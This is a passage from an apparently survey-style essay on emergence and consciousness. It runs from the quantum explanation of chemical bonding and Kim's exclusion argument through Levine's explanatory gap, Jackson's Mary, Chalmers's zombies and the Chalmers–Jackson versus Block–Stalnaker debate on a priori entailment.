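Here E₀ is the energy of a single atom, Q is the electrical energy between the two atoms if each electron stays at its own nucleus, and S measures how much the electrons' clouds overlap. The term A comes from the swap. It is negative at bonding distances, so the state with the plus sign has less energy than two separate atoms, and the atoms bond. The calculation gave a bond energy of about 3.1 electronvolts, two thirds of the measured 4.7. By 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge had reduced the error to about one per cent with a better description of the electrons.

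The theory also explains the proportions that had puzzled Broad. Only two electrons, with opposite spins, can share the bonding state, so there is no place in the molecule for a third hydrogen atom. None of this required a sample of hydrogen gas or a law that applies only to hydrogen molecules. Hendry recounts in *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation* that the physicist Paul Dirac declared in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were known.

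McLaughlin (1992), in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism*, argues that these discoveries ended a tradition that ran from Mill in 1843 to Broad. He restates its main claim in terms of configurational forces, which only certain arrangements of particles can exert, unlike gravity and electrical attraction, which act between pairs. McLaughlin sees nothing incoherent in such forces. As late as 1909, the chemist Walther Nernst thought that bonding might involve a force of its own. Even Schrödinger's equation could accommodate configurational forces with an added energy term for the special arrangements. But Heitler and London needed no such term, and the later discovery of the structure of DNA made special forces in living things look just as unnecessary. McLaughlin concludes that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for configurational forces.

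Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute this history. They found no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism, and many that welcome it as support. Niels Bohr, whose model of the atom McLaughlin cites, wrote in 1933 that biology must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that cannot be explained. According to Hilbert and Sartenaer, philosophers gave up emergentism because they thought it was obscure. The emergentist Samuel Alexander had asked readers to accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", which did not appeal to a generation that wanted philosophy to be scientific.

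They may well be right about why emergentism went out of fashion. But this does not restore the evidence for it, and they do not contest McLaughlin's claim that configurational forces do not exist. Physicists could now calculate what Broad had offered as the most plausible case of emergent behaviour, whatever philosophers thought in 1930.

Like superconductivity, chemical bonding turned out to have an explanation that people had not found yet. The episode provides less evidence about the smell of ammonia. The chemical facts that Heitler and London derived concern where particles are, how they move and how much energy it takes to separate them. Broad had already said that an archangel might be able to derive facts of this sort but would still be unable to derive the smell. This kind of success is what he expected if chemistry turned out to be mechanical, so it does not count against his claim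 about smell. At most, it gives a general reason to distrust philosophers' judgments about what science will never explain.

### Chalmers's model

Chalmers defends the surviving half of Broad's claim, that consciousness is strongly emergent. He thinks it is the only clear case, mainly because of thought experiments about a colour-blind scientist and a world of physical duplicates without experience. In his model, brains give rise to experiences through psychophysical laws as basic as those of physics. Broad's archangel could deduce the smell of ammonia if he knew both sets of laws. Chalmers argues that the archangel would need no further laws, since all the facts of chemistry, biology and economics follow from the physical facts and the facts about consciousness.

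Stephan (2004), in *Phenomenal Emergence*, shows that Broad's definition covers two quite different situations. The parts of a whole may behave in it in a way that their behaviour elsewhere would not predict, as Broad suspected of silver and chlorine. Or the parts may do exactly what one would expect, while the property does not follow from anything they do, as he believed of smells. Chalmers makes the same distinction between emergent behaviour and emergent qualities. Since one can accept either without the other, there are four possible views:

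| | No emergent behaviour | Emergent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **No emergent qualities** | Physics fixes both what people do and what they feel | Only physical properties exist, but some arrangements of particles follow configurational laws |
| **Emergent qualities** | Epiphenomenalism: experiences arise from brains but have no physical effects | Experiences arise from brains and change what particles do |

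Someone who accepts neither emergent qualities nor emergent behaviour is a physicalist and regards all emergence as weak. Broad proposed emergent behaviour without emergent qualities for chemistry, and some versions of quantum mechanics may still involve it. In these versions, a quantum system changes smoothly until someone measures it, then jumps to one definite result. Nobody has stated exactly what counts as a measurement. If the definition includes something large, such as a detector, the jump follows a configurational law.

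Combining both types of emergence gives consciousness a role in moving matter. The standard example is the idea that a quantum system jumps when a conscious observer looks at it. Chalmers accepts emergent qualities but leaves open whether emergent behaviour exists. If it does, he thinks quantum mechanics is the most likely place to find it.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim argued that anyone who separates experiences from brain states will have trouble explaining how experiences can do anything. Suppose that a woman opens a bottle of ammonia, smells it and jerks her head back. Three claims about this all seem plausible:

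1. **Mental causes.** The smell made her jerk her head back.
2. **Causal closure.** Every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of her head is a physical event, and signals in her nerves were enough to produce it.
3. **No systematic double causation.** Our movements do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, like the death of a man whom two bullets hit at the same moment.

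If the smell and the nerve signals are different things, the three claims conflict, because the movement would then have two separate causes. The conflict disappears if the smell is some of the activity in her nerves. Anyone who rejects this, as Chalmers does, must give up one of the claims or show that they are compatible. Hilbert and Sartenaer point out that the philosopher Stephen Pepper raised much the same dilemma in 1926.

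The epiphenomenalist denies that mental states cause anything. On this view the nerve signals produce both the smell and the movement, so the smell regularly comes before the movement without causing it. In 1874 Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the engine. The view is consistent, but it awkwardly implies that when the woman says "That smells awful", the smell plays no part in producing her words. It also implies that experience plays no part in producing what philosophers have written about it, including the case for epiphenomenalism.

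Others reject closure, which is an empirical claim, not a truth of logic. The philosopher David Papineau has traced much of the evidence for it to physiology. Over the twentieth century, biologists learned in great detail how nerve cells work and found no special mental force. Configurational laws would not by themselves give the smell a causal role. Stephan notes that they are compatible with closure because the arrangements that trigger them are physical.

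The philosopher E. J. Lowe found a gap in the wording of the closure claim. If a brain state produces the smell and the smell then acts on the nerves, the brain state is still a sufficient physical cause of the movement, even though it acts through the smell. To rule this out, Kim needs a stronger claim, that the chain of physical causes has no nonphysical links. Physiology supports this claim too, since nobody has found a point in the nervous system where one signal fails to account for the next.

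Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, object that closure does not follow from physics. The equations of physics describe how the state of a system changes over time. A causal claim also specifies a direction from cause to effect and what would happen if someone intervened. They therefore think that a causal model can include mental causes while a physical model of the same system remains fully deterministic. This is a reasonable defence of psychology, but it does little to show that the felt smell has any effect. If earlier physical states alone determine how the woman's head moves, we still need to know whether it would have moved the same way if she had felt nothing. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi take no position on felt qualities considered in isolation.

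Non-reductive physicalists, who hold that mental states depend entirely on physical ones without being identical to them, object to the third claim. Two bullets that strike together are a coincidence because neither depends on the other, but a mental state depends on the brain state that realises it. Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. We can say that it pecked because the triangle was red or because it was scarlet without implying a coincidence, since being scarlet is a way of being red.

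Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, uses a similar idea to distinguish weak from strong emergence. A weakly emergent state has some of the causal powers of its physical base and no others, while a strongly emergent state has at least one new power. If the smell is weakly emergent, its power to move the woman's head is one that her brain state already has, so a single exercise of that power is enough to produce the movement.

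Chalmers cannot use this reply, because it requires that the brain state could not exist without the smell, just as nothing can be scarlet without being red. If a separate law of nature adds the smell, the brain state could in principle exist and move the head without the smell.

Kim thought that beliefs and desires escape the argument because we can define them by what they do. Whatever does the job of a belief in the brain is the belief, so there is no second cause. But he doubted that anyone could define the felt quality of a smell that way. He called his 2005 position "physicalism, or something near enough", because it left these qualities outside the physical account and without effects of their own.

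### Would a brain have to break the laws of particle physics?

Experiments can determine whether brains show emergent behaviour, and the physicist Sean Carroll argues that particle physicists have already done most of the necessary ones. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), he starts from the theory that describes the known particles and forces in everyday conditions. According to this theory, the electrons and nuclei in a brain interact almost entirely through electromagnetism. Consciousness could change their motion only through something the theory leaves out.

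One possibility is an unknown particle or force. But in quantum field theory, any particle that can push an electron can also appear when electrons collide with their antiparticles. If it were light enough and interacted strongly enough to matter in a brain, colliders would already have produced it. Heavier particles could escape detection, but at lower energies their influence typically falls in proportion to the square of the energy. Chemical reactions in the brain involve about one electronvolt per electron, and colliders have reached well over 10¹¹ electronvolts. As a rough estimate, the effect of such particles on the brain would be no more than one part in 10²².

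The other possibility is that known particles follow different rules inside a brain. The theory also excludes this, because its equation for an electron refers only to the fields at the electron's own location. An electron in a nerve cell therefore can't behave differently just because it is part of a brain. A configurational law would require it to, so the law would contradict the equation, not just supplement it.

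The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder likewise holds that strong emergence would conflict with the standard model of particle physics, but she has described a possible loophole. The strengths of interactions change with the scale of measurement. If they changed irregularly enough, their values at small scales might not determine their values at large ones. Nobody has found a real system that behaves like this.

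Physicists have tested the theory mostly on a few particles at a time, though with great precision. Its prediction for the electron's magnetism, for example, agrees with measurements to about one part in a trillion. To apply the theory to brains, Carroll has to assume that particles obey the same local laws in every arrangement, an assumption Broad would have questioned. But Broad expected new laws to appear in complicated arrangements of atoms. Chemists have spent a century calculating the properties of molecules without finding any such laws, so the burden of proof is now on anyone who thinks brains are different.

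None of this bears on emergent qualities that have no effects. If the smell of ammonia has no effect on any electron, no collider could provide evidence for or against it. Closer to Truth's *Emergence* quotes the physicist Paul Davies as saying that strong emergence cannot succeed where the microscopic level is causally closed, because there is no room for additional principles. This is true of principles that govern behaviour but not of psychophysical laws, which would specify only what the behaviour feels like.

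### Are the lower-level laws complete?

Drossel argues that even ordinary solids and liquids are strongly emergent, because the microscopic laws do not fully determine their behavior. Several of her arguments concern what people can calculate. For example, she points out that describing the quantum state of a thousand particles would take more information than the universe contains. Even if each particle had only two possible states, the description would require 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, numbers. We therefore cannot do the calculation, but this limit does not rule it out for Laplace's hypothetical calculator, which has unlimited capacity.

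Drossel also stresses that no object is isolated. Water in a pan circulates only while something heats it from below, and everything exchanges radiation with its surroundings. This is a good reason not to derive a system's behaviour from its own parts alone. But the complete microphysical facts include the surroundings too. They also include the initial state of the universe, which, she notes, particle interactions do not explain.

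Drossel's most serious argument concerns quantum mechanics. If we apply its basic equation to a large object, we often get a superposition, in which, for example, the needle of an instrument points in two directions at once, but we only ever see it pointing in one. Anthony Leggett, whom Drossel quotes, infers that quantum mechanics must break down somewhere between the atom and human consciousness. Chemists usually avoid the problem by assigning definite positions to the nuclei in a molecule before they calculate what the electrons do. Drossel regards this step as borrowed from classical physics. If she is right, even the derivation of ammonia's structure relies on an assumption that the quantum equation does not supply.

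This qualifies Dirac's claim about chemistry, but it doesn't bring back Broad's chemical laws. For very small molecules such as hydrogen, physicists can treat the nuclei as quantum particles too, and doing so hardly changes the bond energy. The difficulty is also the same for all large objects, so it isn't specific to silver chloride.

Only some of the proposed ways to deal with the missing step involve strong emergence. Drossel and the physicist George Ellis have proposed that the larger, classical surroundings make a quantum system settle into one result, which would be a case of the whole acting on its parts. Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber instead proposed a new law under which each particle has a chance of about one in 10¹⁶ per second of jumping to a definite position. A lone particle almost never jumps, but an object with 10²³ particles undergoes about ten million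 jumps every second, which is enough to keep it in one place. This would be new physics without strong emergence, because the law applies to particles individually.

In the many-worlds interpretation, which Carroll favours, no law is missing because all the results occur, each in its own branch of reality. Drossel rejects this interpretation because it gives up a single history shared by all observers. Much of her disagreement with Carroll is therefore about how to interpret quantum mechanics, which physicists have not settled.

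### What observations would count

Carroll's argument would fail if someone found an ion or electron in living brain tissue that moved differently from how the surrounding fields should make it move. A discrepancy that disappeared under anaesthesia and returned when the patient woke would be especially striking, though experimenters would first have to rule out ordinary changes in the tissue. Nobody has tracked the particles in a brain closely enough to exclude a small effect like this.

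Drossel's view that quantum mechanics has limits implies, by contrast, that interference should stop at some size, even with perfect isolation. Physicists can send a particle along two paths at once and detect the interference between them, and they have done this with clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms. If they found a size limit, quantum mechanics would be incomplete, but that would still not establish strong emergence. If the limit depended only on the number of particles or their mass, a law like the one Ghirardi and his colleagues proposed could explain it. Physicists would also have to show that two objects with the same mass and particles behave differently because, say, only one of them works as a measuring device, and that no law about the particles accounts for the difference.

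So far, the experiments have counted against the best-known alternatives. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, reports that they have narrowed the range in which the most studied models of spontaneous jumps could still be true, so much that it would seem "a little conspiratorial" for the truth to lie in what remains. Kent still expects physicists to find something beneath quantum theory, and lists experiments that could link it to consciousness, including searches for unexpected results from quantum computers, experiments on living organisms, and tests of entangled particles in which two widely separated people observe the outcomes directly.

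Kent gives a probability of 0.2 that there are new physical laws connected with consciousness. The main evidence against them is that known physics describes living creatures very well, with no dramatic anomalies, so any new effects would have to be very subtle. Kent's main reason for taking them seriously is an argument about evolution that William James put forward in 1879.

### Why would useless feelings fit so well?

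We generally enjoy things that help us survive, such as food and rest, and suffer from things that harm us, such as burns. This makes sense if feelings influence what we do, because animals that enjoyed burns would have died out. But if feelings have no effects, natural selection cannot act on them. An animal whose brain made it flee from fire would survive equally well whether fleeing felt delightful or like nothing at all. Kent concludes that an epiphenomenal consciousness would be implausibly fine-tuned, because it would look like a well-developed mechanism for survival but contribute nothing to survival.

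An epiphenomenalist can answer that the psychophysical laws might produce the match between feelings and behaviour by themselves. If a simple law makes any brain process that drives avoidance feel unpleasant, evolution only has to shape the avoidance and the right feeling will follow. This replaces a long series of coincidences with one large one, because nature would have to contain, among all the possible laws, one that makes feelings suit behaviour they do not affect.

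James's argument supports physicalism as much as it supports a consciousness that moves particles. If pain is identical to a certain brain process, selection for the process is selection for the pain, and there is no correlation between two separate things to explain. The argument therefore favours new physical laws only for people who, like Kent, have already rejected physicalism on other grounds.

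Giving consciousness effects does not fully explain the match either. A new law might let pain influence nerve cells, but it would also have to make pain push an animal away from a fire rather than towards it. Kent says he is still struggling even to sketch a model in which consciousness has effects and its usefulness in evolution follows from them.

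## Why consciousness seems harder to derive than water or heat

Experimenters have found no particle that behaves differently because it is in a brain, so the case for psychophysical laws rests on the claim that nobody, however well informed, could work out the facts about experience from the physical facts. The philosopher Joseph Levine introduced the term "explanatory gap" for this difficulty in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), where he compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres. C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry, among other things, signals of dull, lasting pain, but philosophers use them as a stand-in for whatever process in the nervous system turns out to go with pain.

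### From Kripke's argument to Levine's

Levine adapted an argument that Saul Kripke published in the early 1970s. Kripke held that if heat is molecular motion, this is true in every possible world, because "heat" and "molecular motion" each refer to the same thing whichever world we use them to describe. Yet both of Levine's sentences look as though they might have been false.

Kripke could explain why it seems that heat could exist without molecular motion. Someone who thinks she is imagining this is really imagining something other than heat that could warm her skin and make thermometers rise. The same explanation fails for pain. If we imagine a creature that feels pain but has no C-fibres, we cannot say that it only has something that feels like pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that "pain is the firing of C-fibres" looks as though it could be false because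 it could be. Since an identity that could be false is false, he argued, pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

Levine kept the contrast but rejected the conclusion. People can imagine things that are impossible, and a materialist may insist that pain without C-fibres is one of them. He asked why only one of the two sentences leaves us unsatisfied. Before people knew about molecules, they thought of heat as whatever makes mercury expand, makes some gases rise and produces sensations of warmth. Physics shows how moving molecules do the first two, and there is nothing more to understand about heat itself. (Why warmth feels as it does is a question about the person, and belongs with the question of pain.) Pain has a causal role too, since it warns us of damage and makes us pull away, and the firing of C-fibres could explain that. But by "pain" we also mean how it feels, and nothing about the firing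 of C-fibres explains why it should feel that way rather than some other way. Even if pain is the firing of C-fibres, we have to accept the feeling as a brute fact.

Levine's explanatory gap is a claim about what we can explain, and he said explicitly that it does not let us infer that materialism is false. He also considered the reply that physics has brute facts too. Nobody has derived the strength of gravity from anything more basic, but we do not feel that the fall of an apple is unexplained. Levine answered that consciousness occurs only in highly organised systems, and that it would be odd for a basic fact of nature to first appear in such systems. This should trouble a materialist, but it would not have troubled Broad, who expected basic laws at that level of organisation.

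Levine has since moved closer to Broad's view. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, his 2001 book *Purple Haze* presented a standoff in which the physical effects of conscious states are a strong reason to think they are physical, but no physical account seems able to capture them. In 2019 he wrote that he inclined strongly towards strong emergentism, on which experiences arise from brains according to basic psychophysical laws. In another 2019 paper, *On the Meta-Problem*, Levine argues that the key to consciousness is acquaintance, our direct awareness of what we experience, though he admits that it is unclear how this awareness can provide data for a theory.

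### Why water boils, and why red looks red

In *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine's Explanatory Gap Argument*, Seeger traces how Levine's contrast grew into a general account of explanation as a two-step process. We first analyse the higher-level notion by its role, usually by saying what causes the thing and what it causes. We then show that something at the lower level fills that role. In *On Leaving Out What It's Like* (1993), Levine changed his main example from heat to water.

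A liquid boils when bubbles of its own vapour grow inside it instead of collapsing, so to explain boiling we need to find out what lets the bubbles grow. Water consists of H₂O molecules that attract each other strongly. Moving one from the liquid into the vapour takes about 6.8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which is 13 times kT, the typical scale of thermal energy, at water's boiling point. Only unusually energetic molecules escape, and their number rises steeply with temperature. If L is the energy needed for each molecule, the pressure of the vapour is roughly

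p ∝ exp(−L/kT)

At 20 °C, water's vapour pressure is about a fortieth of atmospheric pressure, so the atmosphere would crush a bubble of vapour at once. At 100 °C the two pressures are equal and the bubbles can grow. On the summit of Everest, where the air pressure is a third of that at sea level, the formula gives a boiling point of about 71 °C. It also shows why hydrogen sulphide, which has sulphur in place of water's oxygen, boils at −60 °C: its molecules attract each other much more weakly. Levine contends that once we understand all this, we cannot conceive of H₂O failing to boil at its usual temperature.

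Suppose we try to explain in the same way why a ripe tomato looks red. Defined by its role, seeing red is the state that ripe tomatoes normally cause in us, that lets us tell them from unripe ones and that makes us call them red. A ripe tomato reflects mainly light with wavelengths above about 600 nanometres, which excites the eye's long-wavelength cone cells more than its medium-wavelength ones. Other cells respond to the difference between the two signals and pass it on towards the visual cortex, where activity helps to guide reaching and speech. Scientists are still missing many details, but each new one would help to explain how we sort tomatoes and what we say about them.

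This account doesn't mention how red looks. If we leave the look out of the role, the explanation succeeds, but it explains only sorting and naming. If we define seeing red as the state that does all this and also looks a certain way, nobody knows what a description of cells would have to contain to explain the look. Levine gives the example of R, the full physical description of someone seeing a ripe apple, and G, the same for a cucumber. We can imagine G going with the look apples have for us as easily as we can imagine R doing so. We can't swap the descriptions of water and hydrogen sulphide in this way, because the attraction between the molecules determines which liquid boils at the higher temperature.

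Many philosophers have applied the two steps to the mind anyway. *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* outlines their argument that if analysis shows a mental state to be whatever has a certain causal role, and experiments find that a brain state has that role, the two are the same state. This works if the role is all we mean by the mental state. Levine replies that we can still ask why a state with the role of pain should feel the way pain does. He cites the philosopher Ned Block's example in which the whole nation of China satisfies a complete functional description of pain, and it seems quite possible that the nation feels nothing.

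### Mary and the tomato

Several popular arguments for dualism go further than Levine did. According to Chalmers in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, they all move from a gap in our knowledge to a gap in nature. Frank Jackson's 1982 argument is probably the most famous. In the story, retold by Sobrado (2025) in *Conversation with Frank Jackson*, a brilliant scientist called Mary has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about light, eyes and brains. Then she leaves the room and sees something red.

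1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing red.
2. When she sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. To learn this is to learn a fact that she did not know before.

It follows that some facts about seeing red are not physical. Jackson said in The Philosophers' Magazine (*Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*) that the argument has a long history. Broad's archangel, who knew everything about ammonia except its smell, was in much the same position as Mary.

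A critic can reject the first premise, that Mary knows every physical fact, because she knows only what people can write down in black and white. If matter has an inner nature that no equation describes, and red looks as it does because of that nature, she has missed a physical fact. This reply may save physicalism, depending on what counts as physical, but it does not help physical models explain consciousness, because Mary's books already contain everything such a model could.

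Daniel Dennett denies the second premise. In his version of the story, Mary's captors try to trick her with a blue banana, and she notices at once because she knows exactly what effect each colour should have on her. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* explains that, in his view, we cannot properly imagine anyone with complete physical knowledge, so we picture someone who knows a great deal and judge what *she* would learn. This is a fair warning about the thought experiment, but Dennett's story shows only that Mary could recognise the banana's colour by its effects, not that she could have known in advance how it would look. To show that, he would need to give some idea of how she could deduce it.

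The third premise has attracted two well-known replies. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow proposed that Mary gains abilities instead of facts. She can now recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it, and nobody can learn these skills from a book, just as nobody can learn to ride a bicycle from one. Mary surely gains these abilities, but it is less clear that they are all she gains, because someone who cannot form mental images still seems to know what red looks like while staring at a tomato. Mary might also have guessed in the room how red would look and later found out that she was wrong, and an ability cannot confirm or refute a guess.

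According to the other reply, Mary learns an old fact in a new guise. A reader may know that Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri and be surprised to hear that Mark Twain was born there, though it is the same fact. Likewise, Mary already knew about a certain brain state from the outside, and now knows it by being in it. Chalmers and Jackson point out that the cases differ, because someone who knew everything else about Clemens, including that he had published *Huckleberry Finn* under the name Twain, could deduce that Clemens and Twain were the same person. The surprised reader lacks some of this information, but Mary has all the physical information, so defenders of the reply have to explain why she could not make the deduction. Many of them appeal to the special concepts we use to think about our own experiences.

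Jackson has since become a physicalist. He tells Sobrado he believes that our experiences represent how things around us are, and that we can recognise what they represent. On this view, to see a tomato as red is to represent its surface as having a certain position in a three-dimensional colour space of hue, saturation and lightness, and to recognise that one is doing so. In her room, Mary could calculate this position from the light the tomato reflects, though the calculation would be complicated. Outside, she recognises it, much as we can recognise a face without anyone telling us we have met the person before. Jackson says this view dissolves the explanatory gap.

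Closer to Truth reports Levine's objection that a full account of what a state represents can still leave out how the state feels. A colour meter in a paint shop also assigns surfaces a hue, a saturation and a lightness, and a short program could make it track its own readings, but few people think it sees red. Jackson can answer that a mental state needs a much richer role than the meter's, but he then has to explain how that role accounts for the look of red, which was the original question. He admits he sometimes still feels the force of his old view.

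### From conceivable to possible

In the philosophical sense, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences. It eats the tomato, says that it tastes delicious and complains if someone takes it away, all for the same physical reasons as the original. Nobody thinks that there are any zombies. Chalmers uses them for an argument about whether the physical facts are enough to produce consciousness:

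1. We can conceive of a physical copy of our world in which nobody is conscious.
2. If we can conceive of such a world, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.

"Conceive" has to mean more than picturing something. Anyone who has just read the rules of the Game of Life can picture the R pentomino growing forever, but the rules make it settle down. A zombie world may contain a similar hidden contradiction, which we miss because we know so little about brains. So the first premise has to be that even an ideal reasoner would find no contradiction. The fact that people can easily imagine zombies is weak evidence for that, since someone ignorant of chemistry might just as easily imagine a physical copy of a cell that was not alive.

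The usual objection to the second premise is that water is H₂O in every possible world, although people who know no chemistry can conceive that it is not. Chalmers answers, much as Kripke did about heat, that these people are conceiving of a world where some other clear liquid fills the rivers. That world is possible, even if they are wrong to call the liquid water. To explain zombies away like this, we would have to say that the copy lacks only something that resembles consciousness from the inside, but anything that resembles consciousness from the inside is consciousness.

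Some physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They hold that brain states necessitate experiences, but that no reasoning could reveal this. Chalmers and Jackson object that such a necessity would be unlike any other, because an ideal reasoner with enough information could work out that water is H₂O. They think a basic connection of this kind between two natural phenomena is just what we mean by a law of nature. Physicalists may reply that consciousness is unusual in other ways too. According to Closer to Truth, Levine considered it an open question whether what we can coherently conceive is any guide to what is possible, and thought the zombie argument assumed the answer.

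The philosopher Katalin Balog objected in 1999 that a zombie could make the same argument. The premises would be true when the zombie stated them, but the conclusion would be false, since everything in the zombie's world is physical. Chalmers and Jackson respond that one of the premises would not be true, because a zombie that says "I am conscious" is either mistaken or saying something that is neither true nor false. This seems right if "conscious" means the same thing in both worlds. Balog could reply that the zombie's word refers instead to one of its brain states.

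Few people dispute the third premise, which follows from the definition of physicalism. The exceptions are critics who believe matter has an inner nature that physics leaves out. The world we conceive of copies only what physics describes, so if consciousness depends on that inner nature, the copy is incomplete and its lack of consciousness is unsurprising.

### Structure and dynamics

The stories about Mary and the zombies concern someone who has all the physical facts or a world that shares them all. They ask us to judge that these facts would not be enough, but they give little indication of why. Chalmers has another argument that does:

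1. A physical description specifies only structure and dynamics.
2. From structure and dynamics, one can deduce only more structure and dynamics.
3. What an experience is like is not just a matter of structure and dynamics.

Structure is how the parts are related, and dynamics is how they change. The first premise is easiest to see with an electron. Its mass measures how much force it takes to accelerate it, and its charge measures how strongly it repels or attracts other charged things. Physics describes only what the electron does. If the premises are true, no physical description entails what it is like to see red.

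The first premise is very plausible, at least for any physics like ours, if we understand "structure" broadly enough to include positions, times and causes. The broad meaning is needed because physics is about real things in space and time, while mathematicians could study a bare structure without mentioning space. A future physics might contain something else, but if it added experience, it would no longer count as physics under Chalmers and Jackson's rule.

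The second premise needs some care, because relations between things can entail what a thing is like in itself. The relations between the atoms of Putnam's peg, for example, entail that it is square, and the peg is square whatever else exists. This could be a problem for Lewtas's related argument in *Physicalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Consciousness* that everything physical is extrinsic, meaning that it depends on relations to other things, while consciousness is at least partly intrinsic. A physicalist could reply that a whole brain gets intrinsic properties from the relations among its parts, as the peg does. Chalmers's argument avoids this problem because a square shape is still an arrangement of parts.

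Most of the disagreement is therefore about the third premise. Jackson's present view implies that it is false, at least for colours. He points out that pink has to lie between red and white, and that anything red has to be very different from green. If we took away all these relations, he thinks, no redness would be left.

People who defend the premise usually reply that two people could have the same relations among their colours but with the hues exchanged, so that tomatoes look to one as cucumbers look to the other. Such an exchange is hard to arrange because the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so the lightness of yellow things would not fit if someone saw them as blue. If colour space is asymmetrical enough, it may rule out every exchange, but that would still not show that there is any experience. A paint manufacturer's database can contain all the similarities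 between colours without anything looking red to it. According to Closer to Truth, Levine now takes the same position, that physical mechanisms can explain how colours resemble each other but not why any experience accompanies them.

This reply depends on the conviction that there is more to an experience than its relations, which also convinces people that Mary learns a fact. The argument therefore gives someone who doesn't share that conviction, such as Dennett, little extra reason to reject physicalism. But the argument does have direct consequences for physical models.

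Imagine a series of increasingly detailed models of a person looking at a tomato. The first contains brain regions and the signals between them. Later ones contain every nerve cell, then every pore in the cells' membranes, and finally every particle. Each model has more parts than the last and gives their positions, timing and rates of change more exactly. If the three premises are true, this added detail is the same kind of information that was insufficient in the first model, so it would not narrow the explanatory gap.

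More detail helped with viscosity because viscosity is a matter of how things move, and a description of colliding molecules is the right type of information for deriving it. The undecidable grids are difficult because a reasoner might need infinitely many steps. For the brain, someone could complete all those steps and still have only an account of where things are and what they do next. But if the third premise is false, we may lack the right concept, as physicists did with superconductivity, and a finer model might help someone find it.

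### Could anyone deduce that water is water?

So far, the contrast between consciousness and everything else has assumed that the facts about water follow from physics. Chalmers and Jackson defend this assumption. They hold that the microphysical facts, a statement that this list is complete, information about where we are, and all the facts about what it is like to be each conscious being at each moment together a priori entail every ordinary truth about things such as water, life and heat. This means that someone could work out these truths from that information by reasoning alone. Chalmers and Jackson are inclined to believe the same of all other truths, but do not argue for it.

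They include the facts about experience because we recognise many things partly by how they seem to us. To know whether something is hot or green, we arguably have to know what experiences it causes. They illustrate the thesis by imagining a machine that combines a supercomputer, which stores the physical facts and calculates their large-scale consequences, with a virtual reality device that lets the user have any of the experiences. The user could zoom in on a lake and find out what its contents are made of and how they flow, look and taste. She would then hardly need an experiment to find out whether the lake contained water.

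She would not need a definition of water either. Chalmers and Jackson support this with an example about knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Nearly everyone can tell, without further evidence, that Smith's belief is true and reasonable but isn't knowledge, even though philosophers have tried for decades to define knowledge and failed. If we can judge Smith's case correctly without a definition, the machine's user can do the same with the lake.

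Chalmers and Jackson say that this reasoning does not apply to consciousness itself. If we remove the facts about experience from the starting information, the machine's user has plenty of information about structure and dynamics, but no obvious way to work out what anything is like. They conclude that if there is no way to do so, physics cannot explain consciousness as it explains water, though they do not claim in their paper to have proved that there is none.

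The paper is mainly a reply to Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, who had argued in 1999 that not even water passes this test. One of their examples is ghost heat. Suppose that in our world molecular motion does everything heat does, but some nonphysical stuff does it all at the same time. There would then be two kinds of heat, so the physical facts alone cannot entail that heat is molecular motion. Chalmers and Jackson reply that ghost heat is ruled out if we add the statement that the list is complete. Block and Stalnaker had expected this answer and objected that the statement is not part of physics. They are right, but this does not seem to matter much, because the thesis openly includes the statement as an extra premise, and that premise mentions neither heat nor water.

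Block and Stalnaker's more serious objection is that our verdicts about imaginary cases depend on what we have learned about the world, including a scientific preference for simple theories, as well as on our concepts. If so, the facts and the meaning of "water" are not enough to deduce that the stuff in the lake is water. Chalmers and Jackson reply that learning may give us our concepts without being the evidence for our verdicts. They add that we can reach verdicts about imaginary worlds that are not simple, and a belief that our world is simple could not justify those verdicts. They also argue that someone with the complete facts could work out from them how simple the world is.

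Other philosophers are not convinced. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* argues that the reasoning from particles to lakes relies on principles linking the two levels, which Chalmers and Jackson cannot account for without making their thesis trivial. Thomas Polger also thinks their arguments for the thesis fail. He points out that if nobody could deduce the facts about water, which is plainly physical, Chalmers could no longer use the failure to deduce consciousness as evidence that it is not physical.

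### If Block and Stalnaker are right

On Block and Stalnaker's view, scientists found that water and H₂O always go together and inferred that they are the same thing, because this was the simplest explanation. Scientists can then use this identity to explain other facts, but it makes no sense to ask why the identity itself is true, because "identities don't have explanations". If neuroscientists found that pain and a certain brain process always go together, they could make the same inference. They still could not deduce the pain from the brain process, but on this view the same is true of water and H₂O.

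The gap would then have to be something other than a missing deduction. Papineau (2011) draws this conclusion and holds that the impression of a gap comes only from an intuitive conviction that dualism is true. We feel that pain must be something more than the brain process, so we keep asking why the process produces it, although nobody asks why H₂O produces water. This would explain why the question feels so persistent, but it does not explain where the conviction comes from or show that it is wrong.

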